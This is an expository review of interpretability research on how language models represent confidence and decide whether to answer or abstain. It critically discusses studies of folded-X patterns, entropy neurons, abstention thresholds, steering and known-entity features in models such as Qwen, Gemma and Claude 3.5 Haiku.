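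### Comparing cities from memory

To test the theory without images, Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen which of two large cities had more people. They measured the evidence by the ratio of the true populations, although the model could use only what it had learned about the cities in training.

Across 50,000 pairs, Qwen was right 61.8% of the time. It also favoured whichever city came first, choosing the two equally often only when the second was about 1.7 times as large. The true ratio predicted individual choices poorly, but the margin still showed the folded X, with a slope of +0.304 on correct answers and −0.145 on errors. In Gemma 3 the slopes were +0.678 and −0.589. Gemma was given every pair in both orders, which balances out any preference for the first city.

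The margin only slightly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones here, with an AUROC of 0.59 in both models. A signal can therefore have the structure the theory predicts and still poorly predict whether a particular answer is right. If the model has learned the wrong populations, a large margin may accurately reflect strong but mistaken evidence.

Stated confidence seems to follow the pattern less closely. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) compared people with GPT-4 on 60 questions. GPT-4's confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers less clearly than people's did, and the separation varied with the answer format. One possible reason is that stated confidence is a second-order judgment, meaning a judgment about the answer.

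### Keeping or withholding an answer

The researchers also tested whether the margin predicts what a model does next. They showed Qwen its earlier answer on the contrast task and told it to withhold the answer unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. The answers it gave were 99.95% accurate, compared with 92.2% for all its original answers. The margin predicted which answers it would withhold with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the strength of the evidence.

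Kumaran and colleagues call this behaviour near-optimal because it agreed on 91.6% of trials with a simple rule that withholds the answers with the smallest margins. But two unrelated policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers would agree on about 78% of trials by chance. Qwen also did not apply the stated 60% threshold, since the answers it withheld were correct 91.2% of the time. The researchers had tried other prompts, but the model kept almost every answer under more permissive ones and withheld almost every answer under stricter ones. The result supports the claim that the model ranks its answers by something close to the margin, but not that it converts the margin into an accurate probability. The evidence is also only correlational, because the researchers did not change the margin. Causal evidence comes from separate experiments on factual questions.

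### Where the pattern breaks down

The folded X did not appear in more complex images. The researchers used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes containing objects of various shapes, colours and sizes. They blurred the images by different amounts and tested Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 on whether two groups contained the same number of objects, or whether a particular kind of object was present.

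The margin still helped predict correct answers. Using it alongside the amount of blur as a predictor raised the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072, and in the cases the researchers could test, it remained informative after they accounted for features such as crowding. On correct answers, the margin grew as the images became clearer. On errors, it stayed roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and task but grew in the fourth, Qwen's counting task.

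Kumaran and colleagues do not count the missing folded X as evidence against the theory. They argue that blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the ideal-observer model does not describe the task. This defence is reasonable, but if a missing folded X can always be blamed on the experimenter's model of the task, the theory can be tested only on tasks simple enough to model with confidence.

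### What the folded X can and cannot establish

Research on human perception gives a more specific reason why blur might remove the pattern. *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) gives the example of a driver trying to see in heavy rain whether a traffic light is red or green. The driver can also see the rain, and should be less confident because of it, whichever colour the light appears to be.

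They gave the ideal observer a second noisy signal that indicates how easy each decision is. In their simulations, when this signal was reliable, the observer's confidence rose with ease on both correct answers and errors, a pattern they call the double increase. When the signal was unreliable, the folded X returned. An observer can therefore compute confidence perfectly and still not show the folded X.

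In *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026) found both patterns in the same people. Their participants judged whether striped patches or moving dots tilted to the left or right of a 45-degree line. Tilting the stimulus further from the line produced the folded X, while making it clearer produced the double increase. Artificial neural networks trained on the same tasks showed the folded X in both cases.

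All the tasks on which language models showed the folded X resemble the tilt manipulation, because the experimenters moved the evidence closer to or further from a boundary. Blur resembles the clarity manipulation. The folded X could therefore be missing in CLEVR even if a model computes confidence well, although Xue, Fung and Rahnev found that a neural network can keep the pattern when clarity changes.

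William Adler and Wei Ji Ma raised a related objection in 2018. Even ideal confidence may also fail to produce the folded X when the categories overlap, so that the same stimulus could belong to either one. Kumaran and colleagues reply that the prediction holds for their simple tasks, which have a clear boundary between the correct answers. The objection therefore does not undermine their positive results.

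The more serious objection is that finding the folded X is not sufficient to show which rule a system uses to compute confidence. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025) compared seven rules for turning a network's outputs into confidence, including the difference between the top two outputs, entropy and a Bayesian calculation of the probability of being correct. All seven predicted the folded X.

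To tell such rules apart, experimenters must vary how reliable a stimulus is as well as which answer it favours, as Adler and Ma (2018) argue in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) give an example in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*. Suppose an observer's evidence is always 1 unit to the right of the midpoint. The odds that "right" is correct may be 1.6 to 1 on a hard task, 2.7 to 1 on a medium one and 7.4 to 1 on an easy one. An observer who knows how hard each task is and reports the probability of being correct should give three different levels of confidence, while one who reports the raw strength of the evidence should give the same level each time. People behaved more like the second observer in all three of the study's experiments. In the first, the best raw-evidence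 model fitted all 20 participants better than the best Bayesian model.

Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish these two possibilities for language models. If the margin reflects raw evidence, the same margin of 2 could correspond to 90% accuracy on clear images but 70% on poor ones.

Their contrast between evidence and a "heuristic preference score" also needs qualifying. Suppose a model's margin is partly a preference for cities whose names appear often in its training text. To the extent that this preference is unrelated to population, it acts like noise, and a margin made of evidence plus noise can show all four patterns. The visual experiments relied on this kind of irrelevant influence, since random textures and small shifts in position moved the margin. The results give good reason to think that the margin contains graded evidence about the question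 on simple tasks, but they do not show that it contains only evidence or that the model has combined that evidence correctly.

### Entropy neurons

A model can also change the size of its margins just before the output without changing which answer it ranks first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how certain neurons in the final layer do this.

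A neuron here is one number computed inside a layer. The layer multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Most neurons affect the output by raising the logits of some tokens relative to others. Entropy neurons instead add long vectors in directions that the final matrix maps to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The neurons are named after entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible tokens.

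These neurons work through the rescaling step that comes just before the final matrix, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Leaving out some details of that step, the answer margin is:

margin = (w_A − w_B) · h / s

Here h is the residual stream, s is its size, and w_A and w_B are the rows of the final matrix for the two answers. An entropy neuron increases s but barely changes the numerator. Suppose s is 10 and the neuron adds 17.3 units at right angles to the residual stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new size is about 20, so every margin halves. A margin of 2 becomes 1, and in a two-way choice the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.88 to 0.73. This is the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 2.

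To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons of GPT-2 Small at their average activation, first letting s change and then holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's predictions was similar either way. For six entropy neurons, holding s constant removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. In Llama 2 7B, ablating similar neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

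One neuron in GPT-2 Small had an especially large effect on the model's confidence when text was repeated. Given a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row, the model predicted the second copy with high confidence. Preventing this neuron from rising above its average activation during the first copy cut entropy in the second by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, its activity slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but reduced it on confident mistakes.

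Later studies support the mechanism and show its limits. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reported that ablating three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium affected entropy much more than prediction quality. The neurons cannot work this way in versions of the model without the rescaling step. Those versions were overconfident, though the loss of this mechanism did not fully explain why. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that some activity in the ignored directions strongly affects entropy and some has almost no effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after instruction training, so they do not seem to explain why that training makes models overconfident.

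*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) found that induction heads, attention components that copy text from earlier in the prompt, can both lower and raise entropy when a model answers questions from retrieved documents. Their copying helps the model answer correctly and lowers entropy, but they also activate entropy neurons, which raise it. A correct answer copied from a document can therefore look more uncertain than it otherwise would. For Llama 2 7B answering questions from web passages, adjusting entropy for how active the induction heads were raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers from 0.65 to 0.72.

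### Comparing margins between questions

When entropy neurons change s, the relative sizes of the margins within a single prompt stay the same. If the margin between A and B is twice the margin between A and C, it remains twice as large. Between prompts, a larger margin could mean stronger evidence or just a smaller s.

The folded X makes this less of a concern for the simple visual tasks. If margins had grown mainly because s shrank on easy images, they would also have grown on errors. For blurred scenes, though, a change in s could produce the flat lines that Kumaran and colleagues found. In the unit-noise example, the mean size of d on errors falls from 0.64 to 0.37 as the evidence gets stronger. If a change in s also scaled margins up by a factor of 1.7 over that range, the line would be flat. Researchers could test this by recording s for every image and recalculating the margins with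 s held constant.

Some influences unrelated to the evidence would remain after that correction. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons" in Pythia 410M, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These neurons can change the margin between a common word and a rare one even when the evidence doesn't change. Using single letters as answers reduces this problem. Researchers can reduce it further by swapping which letter stands for which answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did on the contrast task, so that a bias toward one letter favours each answer equally often.

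## Answering or declining to answer

A model that can decline to answer will make fewer errors if it abstains when its evidence is weak. In the visual experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B tended to withhold answers with small margins, but nobody changed the margins to test whether they caused it to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used factual questions to look for evidence that confidence causes a model to answer or abstain.

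They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult factual questions, and had another model write wrong options for each. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options are the correct name, a similar person, a less similar person and "Golden Gate". The study had four phases:

1. The model chose one of the four answers and could not abstain.
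2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which meant declining to answer.
3. The researchers steered the model's activations while it answered questions with this fifth option.
4. The researchers told the model how confident it had to be to answer, and varied that threshold.

Phase 1 provided two confidence signals. Calibrated confidence was the probability of the chosen answer after temperature scaling, which was fitted on a separate set of 1,000 questions. Stated confidence was the level the model chose when shown its answer in a new prompt, from ten options ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model could not yet abstain, so neither signal could have resulted from a decision to abstain.

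Every question in Phase 2 had a correct answer, but the prompt warned that some might not and told the model to choose option 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer.

### A threshold on confidence

The researchers modelled abstention with logistic regression:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · C + β_D · D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the confidence from Phase 1 and D is the difficulty score of the question, which is higher for easier questions. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5. To find the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, set the sum in brackets to zero and solve for C:

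T = −(β₀ + β_D · D) / β_C

Suppose the intercept β₀ is 4, the slope β_C is −8 and difficulty has no effect. The threshold T is then 4/8, or 0.5. At a confidence of 0.3 the sum is 1.6, so the model abstains about 83% of the time. At 0.7 the sum is −1.6 and it abstains about 17% of the time. An equivalent form of the equation is σ((T − C)/τ), where τ is 1 divided by the size of the slope, here 0.125. Kumaran and colleagues call τ the policy temperature. When τ is smaller, the model switches more sharply from abstaining to answering as confidence rises.

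The four models differed widely in how often they abstained:

| Model | Accuracy without the option to abstain | Abstained in Phase 2 | Accuracy on questions answered in Phase 2 | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 56% or 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67% |

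(The accuracies on answered questions follow from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. Its text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen.)

GPT-4o has two thresholds because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The published threshold for the model that uses confidence alone is 77%, but that model's published coefficients, 2.746 and −4.871, give 56%. The 77% may come from a model with more predictors, whose coefficients give about 77% when the other predictors are at their averages.

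A fitted threshold does not show that the model compares its confidence with a stored number. Every logistic curve with a slope crosses 50% somewhere, so the method would give a threshold for any quantity related to abstention. The gradual switch is also hard to interpret. The researchers liken it to the soft, probabilistic rules that people seem to follow, but three of the four models always gave their most probable response, so chance played no part in their choices. Even a sharp rule would look gradual if it applied to a quantity that Phase 1 confidence only partly measures.

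Abstaining also improved accuracy less than it could have. GPT-4o answered 43.4% of the questions in Phase 2, and about three in ten of those answers were wrong. It had got 63.7% of the questions right in Phase 1, so if it had known exactly which ones it got wrong, it could have answered just as many in Phase 2 while choosing only questions it had got right.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, which gave a regression too little data on abstention. Llama may have had a very low confidence threshold for answering, or its decisions to abstain may not have depended on confidence. The results therefore describe how confidence relates to abstention in models that abstain fairly often, not in all assistant models.

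### Other explanations for abstention

Confidence could predict abstention only because both depend on something else about the question. The researchers tested three alternatives:

- **Difficulty.** They ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options in different orders and recorded how often it was right.
- **Available knowledge.** They searched Wikipedia for each question and measured how closely the best result matched it in meaning.
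- **Topic and wording.** They converted each question into a vector that represents its meaning and kept the ten components that varied most between questions.

In a regression for GPT-4o that included all the predictors, a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence changed the log-odds of abstaining by 0.99. The largest effect of any other predictor was 0.11. With confidence held constant, difficulty still predicted abstention in Gemma but had no clear effect in DeepSeek or Qwen.

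These controls are weaker for knowledge and topic than for difficulty. The Wikipedia search failed on 32% of questions, which all received a score of zero, and the ten components captured only 23% of the variation between the question vectors. A model could therefore have learned to abstain on certain kinds of questions without these measures detecting it. Confidence also left much of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained. Confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means the regression does no better than the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Adding all the other predictors raised this to 0.139.

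### Steering Gemma towards an answer

Phase 3 tested causation in Gemma 3 27B. For each question in a separate set, the researchers calculated the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option:

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

They selected 25 questions with large gaps and 25 with small ones, all of which Gemma had answered correctly, and balanced how often each of the four answers appeared in the two groups. Each layer's steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They scaled each vector to 3% of the usual size of the residual stream, then multiplied it by values between −2 and 2.

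Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the 500 test questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These are averages over experiments that each steered a single layer, from layer 30 to layer 40. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 53.7% at the strongest high-confidence setting, as it answered questions it would otherwise have skipped.

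The intervention clearly affects abstention, but perhaps not by changing how confident Gemma is in its answers. The vector comes from a gap that includes the abstain option, "5", so it may just make the model more or less likely to write that number.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to separate the possible routes. Such an analysis measures how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate quantity. Theirs had two:

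- **Confidence redistribution** was the change in confidence in the best answer minus the change in confidence in the abstain option.
- **Policy shift** was the change in how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

Each unit of steering increased the net confidence in answering by 0.107, and each unit of net confidence changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. Each unit of steering therefore changed the log-odds by −0.55 through confidence, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The policy shift accounted for 26.2%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision rule "largely unchanged".

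This analysis cannot rule out that steering directly raised the probability of the abstain option (option 5). Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when option 5 was more probable than every real answer, which is when m was negative. Confidence redistribution is the change in m, so the analysis shows that steering changes Gemma's choice by changing the quantity that determines it, which would be true of almost any successful intervention.

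Suppose Gemma assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 to the four answers and 0.30 to abstaining. An intervention doubles the odds of abstaining relative to each answer and does nothing else. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer falls to 0.31 while abstaining rises to 0.46. The measured confidence redistribution would be −0.25, even though the four answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. The same arithmetic could explain much of the strong negative correlation (−0.89) that the researchers found between changes in the two kinds of confidence.

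The percentages are also inexact. The two routes together seem to account for 93% of the effect, but the estimated direct effect of steering, apart from both routes, was −0.32, or 39% of the total. These shares sum to more than 100%, and the paper notes that effects in a logistic model do not simply add up.

Some evidence suggests that the vector does carry confidence in the answers. In the large-gap group, average confidence was 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for abstaining, so the best answer had about 73% of the probability assigned to real answers. In the small-gap group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so the best answer's share was about 40%. The groups differed in Gemma's confidence in the best answer relative to the others, as well as in its confidence in abstaining, so the vector probably mixes the two.

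Researchers could separate them by building the vector from Phase 1 activations, when there was no option to abstain. They could also check whether steering changes the best answer's share of the total probability assigned to the four real answers. If that share stayed the same while abstention changed, the vector would be acting mainly on the abstain option.

### Telling the model when to abstain

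In Phase 4, the researchers told each model to judge its chance of being right without writing it down, to answer if that chance was above a threshold, and to choose option 5 otherwise. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

Higher thresholds made all four models abstain more, and higher Phase 1 confidence made them abstain less. In GPT-4o the two had effects of similar size, 1.03 for the threshold and 1.09 for confidence on the standardised scale. One extra percentage point of confidence offset 0.66 points of threshold in Gemma, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 1.49 in Qwen. It would have offset one point if the models had applied the threshold exactly.

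DeepSeek followed the instruction only loosely, even though its ratio looks almost ideal. Its policy temperature was 39 percentage points, so the threshold had to rise by about 78 points to move its abstention rate from 27% to 73%. A model can weigh confidence and the threshold correctly against each other even when both only weakly affect whether it answers.

The wording of the instruction also affected how often Gemma abstained. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at the 100% threshold. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at that threshold. Gemma can therefore follow such an instruction, but not reliably.

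In Phase 4, the researchers set the threshold but only measured confidence, so the experiment tests the causal effect of the threshold but not of confidence. It therefore does not resolve the objection to the steering vector, but it makes a coincidence less likely, because confidence measured before the model could abstain predicted the model's behaviour under two quite different sets of instructions.

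A Phase 4 analysis also supports the objection. The researchers repeated their comparison using GPT-4o's confidence in its best answer during Phase 4. This confidence predicted abstention so well that the instructed threshold added little. They concluded that the confidence already reflected the decision to abstain, so they used Phase 1 confidence in their regressions. But the steering vector came from Phase 2 probabilities, which the decision to abstain could have affected in the same way.

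The four phases support the third claim about confidence signals, that changing this direction in Gemma's activations changes whether it abstains. They do not show that the direction represents only confidence in the answer, or that Gemma normally uses it to decide whether to abstain.

### What stated confidence adds

Stated and calibrated confidence from Phase 1 agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.43. Stated confidence was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. Even so, adding stated confidence to a regression that already included calibrated confidence and the controls improved predictions of abstention in every model. In Phase 2, this raised the pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064. Adding calibrated confidence after stated confidence raised it by 0.031 to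 0.087.

Kumaran and colleagues see this as a sign that second-order confidence affects the decision to abstain. A simpler possibility is that both signals are noisy measurements of a single internal quantity. Each would then add information the other lacks, just as two inaccurate thermometers give a better estimate of the temperature than one. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit a second-order account but do not prove it.

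The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its Phase 1 answer. The probes explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% in stated confidence. Adding either signal to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. Probes at the last token of the question, before the model had seen the options, could predict neither signal, so the information depended on the model's processing of the options.

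A probe for correctness did much worse, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. The information it found beyond the two confidence signals did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). Gemma does not seem to have hidden information about whether its answer is correct that it uses only when deciding to abstain. However, a linear probe could miss such information if the model stores it in a more complex form.

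After Kumaran and colleagues accounted for both confidence signals, Gemma's activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Accounting for the full distribution over the four answers lowered this only to 0.75, and the controls for difficulty, retrieval and topic did not explain the remaining signal either. The researchers did not determine what this signal is. The confidence signals they measured therefore do not fully explain abstention, even in Gemma, the model for which they have the best causal evidence.

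A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), proposes that stated confidence measures a model's readiness to stand by its answer. Four models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o, answered questions from SimpleQA and the harder test MMLU-Pro, then rated their confidence on a ten-level scale. They were told only afterwards that they could either show the answer to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC across the eight combinations of model and test. For calibrated token probabilities, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was usually close to zero.

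Kumaran points out that stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 70%, that confidence will predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To test this explanation, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness.

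The follow-up also partly answers the objection about steering. Kumaran took a direction related to stated confidence from Gemma 4 activations recorded before the model was told it could abstain, so the direction could not have come from a comparison with an abstain option. Steering along it still changed the later decision. However, he interprets the direction as representing readiness to commit to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is correct. The result is therefore stronger evidence that an internal state controls abstention than that an estimate of accuracy does.

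### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The threshold model relates confidence to abstention but doesn't describe the computation behind that relationship. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined that computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement network to imitate part of the model using 30 million units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. For a particular prompt, they traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others. Because the replacement is imperfect, this trace is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing the activity of groups of features in that model.

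The main example is a question about a made-up person. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continues with "Pickleball". A guess makes sense here because, in a large collection of text, the name of a sport would almost always follow these words. When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it has no record of him.

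In the chat version, features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect, and the model apologizes instead. The "can't answer" features receive input from other features that are active in nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining seems to be the default. A separate group of features for unfamiliar names strengthens this default.

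When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group. In this account, the model declines unless it recognises something that switches off the refusal, so it doesn't need to detect that it lacks an answer.

Several interventions supported this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues increased the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model stopped apologising and named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

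Other results did not fit as well. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Changes that large can show that features are able to control a response, but not that they usually do.

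### When recognition produces a false answer

The same circuit may explain how a model can invent an answer when it should decline. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, the model said it could not confidently name one.

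None of the known-answer features were active for Batson, so the "can't answer" features prevailed. When the researchers switched the known-answer features on, the model made up a paper. For Karpathy, several of the known-answer and known-person features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline.

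The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name but could not recall any of his papers. Once recognition had suppressed the refusal, the model gave the most plausible answer it had. This explains the error better than calling the model overconfident, because it identifies what could have made the model more likely to answer. Still, one prompt cannot show how many false answers arise this way. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are among the successes.

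### Recognising names in Gemma 2

In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features for known and unknown names and tested them on more questions. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the remaining names.

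They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. For each direction, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown ones, and took the difference. To find directions that work for names in general, they scored each direction by its smallest difference across the four types and picked the highest score. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the differences peaked around layer 9. The "unknown" direction was active for "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, and the "known" direction was active for "LeBron James".

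Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all of them. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and for Wilson Brown it made the model invent an answer. They also changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. Like ablation, this tests whether refusals depend on the direction. They also compared the steering results with those from ten random directions in the same autoencoder. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

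The autoencoders were trained on Gemma's base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant. Its developers later trained the chat version to decline some questions it couldn't answer. Directions from the base model also control refusals in the chat model, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this later training used a distinction between known and unknown names already present in the base model.

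They also found that these directions affect whether the model retrieves facts. Certain attention components in later layers normally copy information from a name to the end of the question, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" direction reduced that attention, even for known names. A signal of this kind therefore reflects how much evidence there is and also changes how much of it reaches the answer.

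The directions had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked it whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "yes" even for names it didn't know. Steering with the "unknown" direction lowered the margin between "yes" and "no" for known names, and the "known" direction raised it for unknown names, though only slightly.

The steering vectors were about twice the size of the residual stream, whereas the strongest vectors that Kumaran and colleagues used in Gemma 3 were about 6% of its size. The models and types of vector differ, so the two figures do not show which signal matters more. But vectors about twice the size of the residual stream can push a model well outside its normal range, so the weight-editing result is more informative about ordinary runs than the steering result.

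A model may recognise a name but be unsure of a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for directions that distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the model answered. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best direction predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unexplained things, such as a fire whose cause investigators had not found. The model can therefore give an answer even when it carries an internal signal of uncertainty about that answer.

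A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extended this work beyond English. It reports that several languages share features for known names, spread over layers 4 to 10 of the model. In Arabic, Gemma confidently associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai, and steering still worked on this false association. This suggests that the features indicate whether the model has information about a name, true or not.

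### How the two accounts fit together

The threshold model and the circuit in Claude have a similar form. In the example with an intercept of 4 and a slope of −8, a model with no confidence would abstain 98% of the time, and this rate falls as confidence rises. The positive intercept corresponds to Claude's "can't answer" features, which promote declining by default, and the negative slope corresponds to the known-answer features that suppress them.

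The two accounts differ in what keeps the model from declining. In the regressions, it is confidence in a particular answer, while in the circuit, it is largely familiarity with a name. The two usually go together because models tend to know more about famous people, but they can differ when someone asks an obscure question about a famous person. If familiarity controls the decision, a model should be about as willing to give Michael Jordan's shoe size at age twelve as to name his sport, whereas if confidence in the answer controls it, the model should decline the shoe size question much more often. Claude's features for known answers may let it distinguish between knowing an answer and recognizing a name, but in the Karpathy example they were active when the model had no correct answer.

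The regressions predict how abstention changes across a thousand questions in four models, and how it responds to an instruction to be more careful, but they don't explain why a model was confident about any one question. The circuit explains why Claude declines to name Batkin's sport and why it credits Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. It doesn't give an abstention rate or show how a confidence threshold set in the instructions would change the result.

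Ferrando and colleagues found that a feature for unfamiliar names makes Gemma 2 more likely to decline and also reduces how much it retrieves about the name through attention. This complicates the threshold model, in which a language model first forms its confidence and then applies a rule to it. Steering such a feature changes both the evidence and the threshold for answering, so a mediation analysis that attributes the effect to only one of them could be misleading.

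Familiarity might also explain part of the abstention signal that Kumaran and colleagues could not account for in Gemma 3. That signal was much stronger after the model read the options, many of which were names. Researchers could test this by measuring features for known names in the same activations and checking how far the leftover AUROC of 0.77 falls after controlling for them.

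## Rating its own answer and catching its own mistakes

A model usually states its confidence after it has written an answer. It could work out the rating only when asked, which Kumaran and colleagues call just-in-time computation in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Or it could assess the answer before being asked and look up that assessment later, which they call cached retrieval. A rating computed on request may reveal little about the model's state before then. A stored assessment could affect other behaviour, such as whether the model notices a mistake.

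### A token that comes before the request

The researchers first had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. In a new prompt, they showed the model each question and the answer it had given, followed by a newline and instructions to choose one of ten confidence levels. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model's next token began the rating.

Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so activations at the newline can depend on the question and the answer but not on the instructions that follow. If the model computes confidence only when asked, the confidence signal should therefore first appear after the newline.

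The model read its answer in this prompt instead of writing it, and the prompt opened with a statement that the model had given the answer earlier. The experiments therefore test whether the model, before it is asked for a rating, assesses an answer it is rereading. They don't directly test Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the model assesses its answer while it is answering.

### Changing the activations at the newline

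For the steering experiment, the researchers built a vector from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

Adding the vector at the newline raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. These effects were largest at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, where the model reports its rating, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the newline had no effect. Something that influences the rating is therefore present before the request for a rating. It could be a finished rating, or it could be information that the model later turns into one, such as how familiar the answer is.

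Patching tested whether the newline's activations are enough to produce the rating. The researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the initial vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which hid the answer from the model. Its ratings fell to the lowest level. The researchers then restored the original activations at one token and one layer, and measured how much of the rating came back:

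recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. If hiding the answer had lowered a rating from 0.85 to 0.05, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it only to about 0.24. Restoring the final colon at a late layer recovered almost all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model produces the rating directly from that token.

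The low recovery at the newline may mean that much of the information reaches the rating by other routes, or that the corrupted activations at all the other tokens keep pulling the rating down. Kumaran and colleagues accept that cached retrieval may be one of several overlapping mechanisms.

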